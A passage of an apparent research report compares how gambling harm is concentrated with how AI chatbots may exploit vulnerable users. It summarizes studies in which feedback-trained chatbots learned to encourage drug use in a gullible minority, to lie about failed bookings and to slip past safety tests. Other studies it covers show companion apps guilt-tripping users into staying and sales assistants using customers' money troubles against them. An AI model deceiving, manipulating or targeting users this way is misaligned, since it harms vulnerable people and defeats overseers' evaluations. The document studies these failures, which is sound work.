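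To put gambling on this scale, *What is the harm?* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2017) turned harms reported by gamblers and the people around them into 798 short descriptions. A panel of 786 members of the public, along with experts who work with gamblers, judged how much each set of harms would lower someone's quality of life. In Victoria, researchers used weights of this kind to estimate a loss of 0.44 for problem gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.13 for low-risk gamblers.

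Several research groups have used such scores to estimate how the total harm is divided among gamblers, and *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes the main results. Blackman and colleagues compared each group's wellbeing with that of non-problem gamblers. Their scores imply that low-risk gamblers bear 46.2% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers 38.5% and problem gamblers 15.3%. A Tasmanian study that used health utility attributed 17.8% to problem gamblers. Baxter and colleagues report that low- and moderate-risk gamblers in Victoria bore 85% of the harm, which leaves 15% for problem gamblers.

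The outlier is New South Wales, where about half of the harm fell on problem gamblers. The survey there covered only 21 harms, all moderate to severe. Leaving out the mild harms roughly tripled the problem gamblers' share.

The answer changes easily with the weights assigned to different groups of gamblers. Baxter and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.1% of Australians were problem gamblers in 2015, 2.6% were at moderate risk and 4.2% were at low risk. The table below multiplies the number of people in each group by the loss per person, first with the Victorian weights and then with much smaller weights for the two milder groups.

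| | Problem gamblers | Moderate risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per 1,000 | 11 | 26 | 42 | 79 |
| Loss per person, Victorian weights | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | |
| Total loss | 4.84 (27%) | 7.54 (42%) | 5.46 (31%) | 17.84 |
| Loss per person, smaller weights | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | |
| Total loss | 4.84 (58%) | 2.60 (31%) | 0.84 (10%) | 8.28 |

Problem gamblers' share of the harm rises from about 27% in the first calculation to about 58% in the second, although nothing has changed for them. Neither result is an estimate for a real place, because the population shares and the weights come from different studies and the smaller weights are invented. But the results show that whether most harm falls on problem gamblers depends on how badly each low-risk gambler is harmed.

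### Is having less money to save a harm?

Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King, two Australian psychologists, think Browne and Rockloff's side has made low-risk gambling look much worse than it is. Their central objection, in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* (2017), is that researchers have set the threshold for harm too low. If any regret or any drop in savings counts as harm, the largest group will always account for most cases, and the prevention paradox will appear for practically any popular activity. They also object to yes-or-no questions, which give the same score to someone who regretted one bad night and someone who regrets gambling every day.

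*Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (Delfabbro, King and Georgiou, 2020) divides the supposed harms of gambling into three kinds. Some are ordinary choices about how to spend time and money. A gambler may have less left to save, just as someone who buys a football season ticket does. Others suggest that gambling has crowded out something important, such as paying the bills. The clearest harms damage another part of life, for example when worry about gambling keeps someone awake. Six of the ten harms low-risk gamblers reported most often in an earlier survey were ordinary choices. About 21% of low-risk gamblers said they had saved less, but only 1.9% had paid bills late and 1.3% had lost sleep from worry.

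Delfabbro, Georgiou and King (2021), in *Measuring Gambling Harm*, tested the effect of scoring on an online panel of 554 gamblers. With yes-or-no scoring, low-risk gamblers had a higher share of the harm, as Browne's group had found. That effect mostly disappeared when people could say how serious a harm was, or how far gambling had caused it. The test was small, with only about 116 low-risk gamblers, but it supports the suspicion that the paradox depends partly on the form of the questions.

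Browne and Rockloff reply that researchers don't need to set a threshold for what counts as harm, because harm is a matter of degree. Raters who judged the descriptions could say that a given set of harms did not reduce someone's quality of life at all, so trivial harms should get trivial weights. Browne and Rockloff concede that raters may exaggerate milder cases because of the stigma around gambling, but think the bias would have to be very large to overturn their conclusion.

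There is also some evidence that the mild harms are signs of real trouble. In a study from Victoria, Australia, described in a 2021 review by Browne and colleagues, people who reported any of five disputed harms, such as reduced savings, had lower wellbeing and more distress than people who reported none. Gamblers who reported no harms were doing as well as people who didn't gamble. Perhaps people report reduced savings only when the loss has begun to affect them.

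The reply is right that adding up degrees of harm makes more sense than counting people above an arbitrary line. But it doesn't show that the weights are correct, and the 0.13 for low-risk gamblers looks far too high. Raybould and colleagues note that it equals the weight for moderate anxiety, although a person can be classed as low-risk for answering "sometimes" to a single PGSI question. In another Victorian result from the 2021 review, only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers reported any of the ten harms on a standard short list. If the others lost nothing, the 29.2% would have to lose about 0.45 each to bring the group's average to 0.13. That is as much as a typical problem gambler loses, which is hard to believe.

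A later study by Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, gives much lower figures. The researchers asked 2,603 Australian gamblers about their own health, rather than having people imagine a gambler's life. They weighted the sample so that people with and without gambling problems had similar backgrounds, and adjusted for drinking, smoking, drug use and mental disorders. Problem gamblers lost 0.099 of health-state utility and moderate-risk gamblers lost 0.051. Low-risk gamblers lost 0.005, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

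With these weights, problem gamblers in the worked example bear 41% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers 51% and low-risk gamblers 8%. So Delfabbro and King seem to have been mostly right about low-risk gamblers. But much of the harm falls on people other than problem gamblers, because the moderate-risk group is large and its losses are real. Browne and colleagues, using different population figures, attribute about two thirds of the harm to people outside the most severe group.

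Adjusting for mental disorders could understate the harm from gambling, because if gambling made someone depressed, adjusting for depression removes part of that harm. Without the adjustments, the loss for problem gamblers rises from 0.099 to 0.137, but the other groups' losses also rise, so the problem gamblers' share in the worked example increases only from 41% to 43%.

Some gamblers with low PGSI scores do seem to be harmed. In *The 20-item Gambling Harms Scale (GHS-20)*, Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2025) found that health falls in nearly a straight line as the number of reported harms rises, starting with the first one or two. This fits with the finding about low-risk gamblers if most of them have no harms and a minority have a few. In that case, the PGSI label is a poor guide to who has been harmed. In *Assessing harm severity*, Gooding, Allami and colleagues (2025) analyse a newer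 questionnaire that grades the severity of harm within most areas of life, which should help with future estimates.

Nobody has properly settled how to account for the enjoyment people get from gambling, which Browne and Rockloff called an important gap in 2017. A later Tasmanian study counted benefits as well as harms and found that gambling probably left Tasmanians worse off overall. But someone who loses a little sleep and has a lot of fun may be better off overall, and there are presumably more such people among low-risk gamblers than among problem gamblers. Subtracting each person's benefits from their harms would therefore probably make the remaining harm more concentrated.

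### How harm rises with spending

The harm estimates so far group people by PGSI score, whereas the strongest revenue figures rank customers by how much they stake. Comparing harm with revenue requires grouping people the same way. In France, gamblers who scored 3 or more supplied about 40% of spending. In the worked example, people with those scores account for 69% of the harm under the Victorian weights and 92% under the newer ones. By this comparison, harm is more concentrated than spending.

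Some of this gap comes from the method, though. The calculations treat people with a score of 0 as the unharmed baseline, so their harm is zero by definition, but they do spend money. In the Japanese count, which had no such baseline, people with a score of 0 reported around 43% of the harms.

Group averages create the opposite bias, because they can only make harm look more evenly spread than it is. They assign every problem gambler the same loss, whether that person is short of money or suicidal. No study has ranked gamblers by total harm and reported the top 1%'s share, so that share can't be compared with the 37% of British online gambling revenue that comes from the top 1% of accounts.

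A *risk curve* gets closer to the question, because it plots the risk of harm against how much people gamble. Its shape determines whether harm is more concentrated than spending. Take the ten app users from the start, who spent between £1 and £50 a month and £100 in total, and suppose that they were gamblers:

- If harm rises in a straight line with spending, the £50 gambler has 50% of the harm, exactly the same as that person's share of the spending.
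- If the curve steepens, so that harm rises with the square of spending, the £50 gambler has 76%.
- If the curve flattens, so that harm rises with the square root of spending, the £50 gambler has 28%.

Protecting a few heavy gamblers would prevent nearly all the harm if harm rises steeply enough with the amount people gamble. But if harm rises in proportion to that amount, or more slowly, moderate gamblers suffer much of it.

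*Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) searched the research published since 2010 and found seven studies of risk curves. Five reported mostly steepening curves. The other two, one from Tasmania and one covering Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, found curves that were straight or flattened at higher spending.

Kesaite and colleagues give more weight to the two studies because the other five treated at least some of their spending measures as categories, which can make a steady rise in risk look like an accelerating one. Suppose every extra £50 a gambler spends adds one percentage point to their risk, and a researcher sorts gamblers into groups who spend around £5, £50 and £500. Their risks are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the researcher spaces the three groups evenly along a graph's horizontal axis, the line steepens sharply, even though each pound adds the same risk.

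The two better studies also have weaknesses. Kesaite and colleagues warn that the four-country study used a method that reduces the influence of extreme cases, which might hide a steep rise in harm among the heaviest gamblers. Another weakness is that such curves usually measure the chance that someone's questionnaire score passes a cut-off, which can't go above 100%. A curve could flatten because most of the heaviest gamblers have already passed the cut-off, while the damage to each of them keeps getting worse. Researchers have hardly begun to draw separate curves for debt, crime or family breakdown, and most of the data are more than twenty years old.

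Spending is also an imperfect guide to who gets hurt, because a loss that a surgeon barely notices can stop a cleaner from paying the rent. Kesaite and colleagues describe a Finnish study in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending. Only 29% of these big spenders were problem gamblers, and a company that looked only at them would have missed 54% of the problem gamblers.

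### Families and suicide

These estimates mostly concern harm to the gambler. According to *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles*, the ten-question list of harms used in much of this research covers only harm from a person's own gambling. Raybould and colleagues also left out studies that looked only at harm to others. Gamblers may not reliably report how their gambling affects their families. In one study that Raybould and colleagues reviewed, gamblers mostly reported personal troubles such as shame and lack of money, while their spouses reported missed bills and arguments. In Singapore, families could lose a parent's income and take on that parent's debts at the same time.

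Counting harm to relatives would spread the harm over more people, since a spouse and two children might suffer along with one gambler. But a few gamblers might also cause a larger share of the total, because problem gambling probably does more damage to a household than an occasional regretted bet.

Suicide is the more serious omission. Browne and colleagues left attempted suicide and the loss of major assets out of the 2025 scale because such rare events add little information to a short questionnaire. That is a sensible design choice, but it leaves out the worst harm. Surveys also can't include people who have died by suicide.

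Even large studies contain few of the people most at risk. *The relationship between Problem Gambling Severity Index scores and suicidality*, a nine-year study of young British adults, includes 2,622 people who completed the PGSI at age 20, only 25 of whom scored 8 or more.

A small number of deaths could add a lot to the total harm. Someone who dies 40 years early loses about 40 years of healthy life, which equals a year of harm to about 300 low-risk gamblers at the Victorian weight of 0.13, or to 8,000 at the newer weight of 0.005. If gambling suicides are as concentrated among problem gamblers as suicide attempts are in the Japanese figures, including them would raise that group's share of the harm, but nobody has good enough data to say by how much.

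Revenue and severe harm are both concentrated in a small share of gamblers, but total harm might not be, depending on how much weight mild harms get. The newer health figures, which seem more believable than the older ones, suggest that problem gamblers bear roughly a third to two fifths of the harm to gamblers' own health, not counting deaths.

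## Do AI developers have an incentive to exploit their most vulnerable users?

AI developers sometimes have an incentive to exploit their most vulnerable users, though not always because they earn more from them, as a casino does. Training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to mistreat the people who approve of harmful replies, even if nobody at the company wants that. Whether the company also earns more from those people depends on what it charges for. A flat subscription gives it little reason to keep someone chatting all night, while advertising and in-app purchases give it more reason to. Nobody has yet shown that an AI company's revenue depends on vulnerable users.

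### How a chatbot can learn to single people out

Late in training, a chatbot writes many replies, and the developer adjusts it to make the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings often come from paid raters or other AI models. They can also come from users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, which are free and plentiful, but users sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this could lead. Their procedure went roughly as follows:

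1. An AI model invents thousands of users and situations. In one setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
2. The chatbot replies. It starts out as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that has already had safety training.
3. Another AI model plays the user and gives the reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. The researchers retrain the chatbot so that replies like the approved ones become more likely and replies like the rejected ones become less likely.
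5. The retrained chatbot talks to more simulated users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop improving.

At first, all the simulated users gave a thumbs up to replies that supported what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, users asked it to book travel but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

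Not everyone wants a therapist to encourage their drug habit, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users were independent and disliked such encouragement, but a minority who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot approved of it. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their drug habits while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

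Training can teach a chatbot to treat even 2% of users differently from the rest. Suppose 100 users each give one point for a reply they like, and two of them like harmful encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice scores 98, one that encourages everyone scores 2, and one that can tell the two groups apart scores 100. Training favours whatever raises the score, so it favours telling them apart, and treating the two users badly doesn't lower the other 98 users' ratings. Compared with giving everyone sensible advice, this raises the average rating only slightly, from 0.98 to 1.

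The users most at risk from training on user feedback are those who reward harmful replies, who aren't necessarily those hurt most by them. If a callous reply devastates someone and they give it a thumbs down, training will make similar replies less likely. A gambling firm's incentive is different because it earns money from customers' losses whether or not they approve.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

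Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues tested their retrained chatbots for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often didn't worsen even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of them had, the scores were the same as before training. That makes sense, because a chatbot that misbehaves only with gullible users will look fine if the test doesn't include any.

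Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of it. The examples did improve the chatbots' scores on the safety tests, which is arguably worse than no effect, since a developer could conclude that the problem was gone.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of retraining. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A customer would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never realise that the weather advice was a way of hiding an error.

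We shouldn't read too much into these experiments. The users were simulated, the models were small even for 2024 (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and each conversation in the therapy setting consisted of a single reply. The user profiles also contained strong hints about who was gullible, although the targeting persisted when the researchers removed the explicit descriptions. Repeating the study with real people would mean letting a chatbot encourage some of them to take drugs, so we shouldn't expect a direct replication.

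The argument depends on some real users approving of harmful replies. That seems a safe assumption, and Anthropic has found that users tend to rate potentially harmful chats favourably.

### Training on real users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as an extra reward in training. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

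OpenAI's account confirms that approval can be a bad guide, but it doesn't confirm the 2% result, because it describes a model that had become more sycophantic in general, not one that singled out a minority.

General sycophancy could still hurt vulnerable people most, because agreeing with someone in a manic episode is more dangerous than agreeing with someone about which sofa to buy. For example, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports that Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like other chatbots with some simulated users, but were far riskier than the others with simulated users who had mania. The audit doesn't show why. Feedback training could have caused the difference, but so could a tendency to match the user's mood.

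OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people regret the next day, but maybe not much with a delusion, which can keep someone satisfied for months.

Meta has trained a chatbot directly on emoji reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" heart, then rewarded the chatbot for writing such replies. When they gave hearts the most weight, the chatbot received 28% more of them from real users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which probably attract many lonely users.

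However, only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. Han and colleagues counted hearts per message, not per user, so a small number of enthusiastic users could account for much of the increase. If the same is true of the training data, a few people strongly influence how the chatbot treats everyone.

The Love-trained chatbot also unexpectedly began saying goodbye too early, sometimes in every reply, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is annoying, but it encourages people to leave rather than keeping them hooked. How a chatbot behaves therefore depends largely on which reaction a company chooses to reward.

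Another Meta team aimed at engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was based on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were. The team also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help choose training examples. They decided against rewarding these reactions directly, partly because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.

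Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did. Both are averages. If 100 people each chat for ten minutes a day, a 19.4% rise adds 194 minutes a day in total, which could mean about two more minutes for everybody or 97 more for each of two people. Only the second would resemble gambling, and the published figures don't show which happened.

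### What another hour of chatting is worth

A gambling company earns more each time a customer loses, so its most profitable customers are those who can't stop. AI companies charge in several ways, some of which make heavy users unprofitable. As an example with invented prices, suppose each message costs a company 1p in computing, and compare a light user who sends 100 messages a month with a heavy user who sends 3,000.

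| How the company charges | Monthly profit from the light user | Monthly profit from the heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| £20 subscription | £19 | a loss of £10 |
| Advertising worth 1.5p a message | 50p | £15 |
| 5p for each message | £4 | £120 |

A company that charges a flat subscription wants people not to cancel, but would prefer that heavy users chat less. Its ideal customer might be someone who sends a few messages a week and would feel terrible about leaving. The company can therefore still gain from users' emotional dependence, though not from long hours of chatting.

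An app earns more from advertising the longer someone uses it, but its revenue from each user is limited by the hours in a day and what advertisers will pay for each hour. In-app purchases needn't have such a limit. They are most like gambling when an app lets customers spend as much as they like at any moment.

Video games have already moved some way in that direction with loot boxes, which are paid bundles of random prizes. A player who wants a particular prize can keep buying, much as a gambler keeps betting, but usually can't win money. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on questionnaires about gambling problems. It isn't clear whether loot boxes cause those problems or mainly attract people who already have them. Even without cash payouts, spending inside games can be about as concentrated as gambling (the Gini of 0.854 among adolescents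 mentioned earlier covers all in-game spending, not just loot boxes).

The big general chatbots make money in several ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and charges for developers' usage. ChatGPT first showed ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than a dollar per user per year. If ad income rises in proportion to use, someone who chats ten times as much as average brings in less than $10 a year from ads. At present this is a weak reason to keep any particular person hooked, though it will get stronger if ads become more lucrative.

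Plus and Pro subscribers don't see ads, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI says that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate system chooses the ads. That system reads the conversation, so what users confide can affect which ads they see. The separation removes the most obvious danger, that the chatbot will recommend whatever an advertiser pays for, but OpenAI still has an incentive to prolong conversations to make more room for ads.

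Companion apps often make money in ways closer to how games do. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, told investors that its consumer products earn money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases paid for with tokens.

### Apps that don't want you to leave

Some companion apps pressure users who try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with each app and end each conversation by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described grabbing the user by the arm.

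| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, was the only one that didn't sell premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves, which is plausible but rests on one app. The pattern is less clear among the other five. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and they had the two worst results and the best one.

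The test also can't show that the companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters. Users may have created many of these characters, and some people presumably want a clingy fictional boyfriend.

The test does show that the apps weren't targeting vulnerable people. They applied the pressure after only four exchanges with a stranger who had given no sign of being lonely or unwell.

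Manipulation also works on ordinary adults. In an experiment, 1,161 Americans each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after the polite farewell and 98 seconds after the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The other four manipulative replies also made people stay longer. The promise of one more thing worked partly by making people curious. Anger led people to send more messages, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer. There was no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

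When the chatbot pretended to grab people by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 125 seconds. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, such a wide spread means that some people stayed far longer than most. We don't know whether those people were lonelier than the others or just enjoyed arguing with a chatbot.

Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. In a later experiment, people who saw the arm-grabbing reply were much more likely to say that they would stop using the app (74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell). Begging the user not to leave had a slightly smaller effect. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people the longest, did not have this effect, so a company that watched only its cancellation figures would keep using it and drop the other two.

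### When exploiting a weakness pays

Businesses that use chatbots to sell things can also make them exploit people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that advise customers on a company's website. They first asked 15 models to choose between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. They then gave each model a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards the option it had not recommended.

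Fourteen of the 15 models did so at least some of the time. To see whether they exploited weaknesses, the researchers compared customers who wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with otherwise identical customers who wrote that money was not an issue. They counted how often the assistant used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's preferred option. One assistant, for example, told a customer to take the $150 voucher because money was tight. In the nine open models, the hidden instruction raised that rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who were not. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points.

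Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way. But customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than the rest, and those who admitted they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know about it.

Newer models aren't reliably better or worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the study, had one of the larger effects, at 21.6 points for customers who were short of money. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit these customers than others, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the hidden instruction. Developers can evidently prevent this behaviour, at least in simple cases.

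These were one-message exchanges with invented customers, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether real people would follow the advice. The instructions always conflicted with the model's own recommendation, whereas a real company will often want to sell something that suits the customer. Still, a single sentence from a business was enough to produce targeting without any special training.

Training models to sell may add to the problem. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that, in simulations, this training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were told to be truthful. The results are for the audience as a whole, so they don't show that the deception was aimed at vulnerable people.

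A company that wants customers to come back has a reason to treat them well, and economists have tried to work out when that reason is strong enough. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers products to a user who slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are. With enough data on similar users, the platform can tell which products are glossy.

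Whether users benefit depends on how long a product's gloss lasts. If users soon see through it, the platform profits most by using its data to offer products they will like, and better AI helps users. If the gloss lasts a long time, the platform profits by offering glossy, low-quality products, and users end up worse off. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of an earlier version of this work, adds that manipulation is more likely when consumers don't understand how a platform can use their data against them.

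On this account, the worst chatbot products would be those whose harm takes months to notice. A user finds out that a restaurant recommendation was bad by the end of dinner, but a companion chatbot that slowly replaces someone's friends could feel good for a year. It also seems to follow that the most profitable users to exploit are those who take the longest to notice the harm, although the published results are about how long a product seems better than it is, not about differences between users.

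### How much of the gambling pattern has anyone found in AI?

The evidence that AI can pick out vulnerable people is much better than the evidence that companies make their money from them:

| What happens in gambling | Evidence for AI chatbots |
|---|---|
| A few customers supply most of the revenue | Some, because most users of free apps pay nothing |
| People with gambling problems are over-represented among those customers | No public data comparing what users spend with how they are doing |
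| Companies identify their most profitable customers and give them VIP treatment | Models target people in simulations, but nobody has shown a company doing this to its users |
| Revenue fell when British operators withdrew from their biggest spenders | No comparable case |

The first row is less informative than it looks, as MiniMax's figures illustrate. In the first nine months of 2025, the company averaged about 27.6 million monthly users and had about 1.77 million paying users, or roughly 6%. (These figures cover all its consumer AI products, including a video generator, and the two counts may not cover the same length of time.) If 94% of users pay nothing, the top 20% supply all the revenue from subscriptions and purchases, compared with 89% in British online gambling. But the same would be true of any app with a popular free version, such as a note-taking app.

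It would be more useful to know how spending is divided among paying users. If nearly all of them have the same flat subscription, few spend much more than the rest. If a few spend thousands on tokens, the comparison with gambling becomes serious. AI companies must have these figures, but none seems to have published them.

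## How common are signs of serious harm among chatbot users?

OpenAI estimates that well under 1% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unusually strong attachment to the chatbot in a given week, which is still more than a million people. It's much harder to say how many of them the chatbot harmed, since people also become psychotic or suicidal without using one.

### What OpenAI counted

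The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers of people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
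| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and it now has more than a billion. If the rates haven't changed, a billion users would include 700,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal intent. The groups overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign.

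The yearly totals could be much higher than the weekly ones. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for the year would also be 560,000, but if different people did so each week, it would be about 29 million. The true number must be in between, because these episodes often last weeks or months.

OpenAI acknowledges that rare signs are hard to count, because even a very accurate detector can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 240 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users would flag about 740 people. That matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users, but about two thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the detector's error rates, so the true figure could be well below 0.07%, or above it if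 the detector misses many cases.

False alarms are common even when researchers search conversations they already know to be troubled. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search the chat logs of 19 people with signs of delusions. The model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all agreed with it about only 82. The model did better with suicidal thoughts, where 69 of 81 flags were correct.

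OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in conversations with people like those in the table. In a deliberately difficult test on psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI didn't say how common unsatisfactory replies were in ordinary use before or after the update, so we can't work out how many of the 560,000 people got one.

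### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Anthropic's chatbot Claude could mislead people or take over their personal decisions in conversations.

They examined 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Three of the scales measure the potential for harm. They cover distorted beliefs, moral judgements that the user hands over to Claude, and personal decisions that the user lets Claude make. Four others measure things that might raise the risk, namely vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence, and treating Claude as an authority. Two of the scales work roughly like this:

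| Rating | Potential for distorted beliefs | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | The user is stable and has enough support |
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass | The user is under some stress but coping |
| Moderate | Claude supports a questionable belief | The user is in acute distress or going through a major upheaval |
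| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user is in a crisis or may be in immediate danger |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076%. In some of these, Claude told people that they were prophets, or that the government was stalking them. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

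These rates are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the model rated even a small fraction of the moderate conversations as severe, the severe rate could be much too high.

Moderate cases seem to be much more common than severe ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and their analysis suggests at least five moderate cases for every severe one. As with gambling, the moderate cases could add up to more harm than the severe ones, depending on how much harm each case does.

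The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which pulls the overall rate down. More programmers using Claude would lower that rate further without making conversations about relationships any safer. Companion apps probably have higher overall rates than Claude because their users discuss a different mix of subjects, but Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude.

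Conversations with more vulnerable, attached or dependent users were more likely to have potential for harm. They were also more likely to contain signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. This fits the idea that vulnerable people are at greater risk. However, the same AI model judged both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same conversation, and a user's distress may make the exchange look more dangerous.

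Signs of actual harm were rarer than potential harm. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief, and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone whose relationship ends over such a message may not come back to tell Claude.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which conversations hurt them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because they knew something had gone wrong.

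Anthropic's percentages are shares of conversations, not people, and one person can have many conversations. The 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues averaged about 250 each, or 4,761 in total. If a chatbot has 76,000 dangerous conversations in a day, they could involve nearly 76,000 people or a much smaller group who keep coming back. The harm is more concentrated in the second case, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which was true because they looked at each conversation separately.

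### Psychosis in medical records

Researchers can use medical records to count patients instead of conversations, and a clinician has met each patient. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026.

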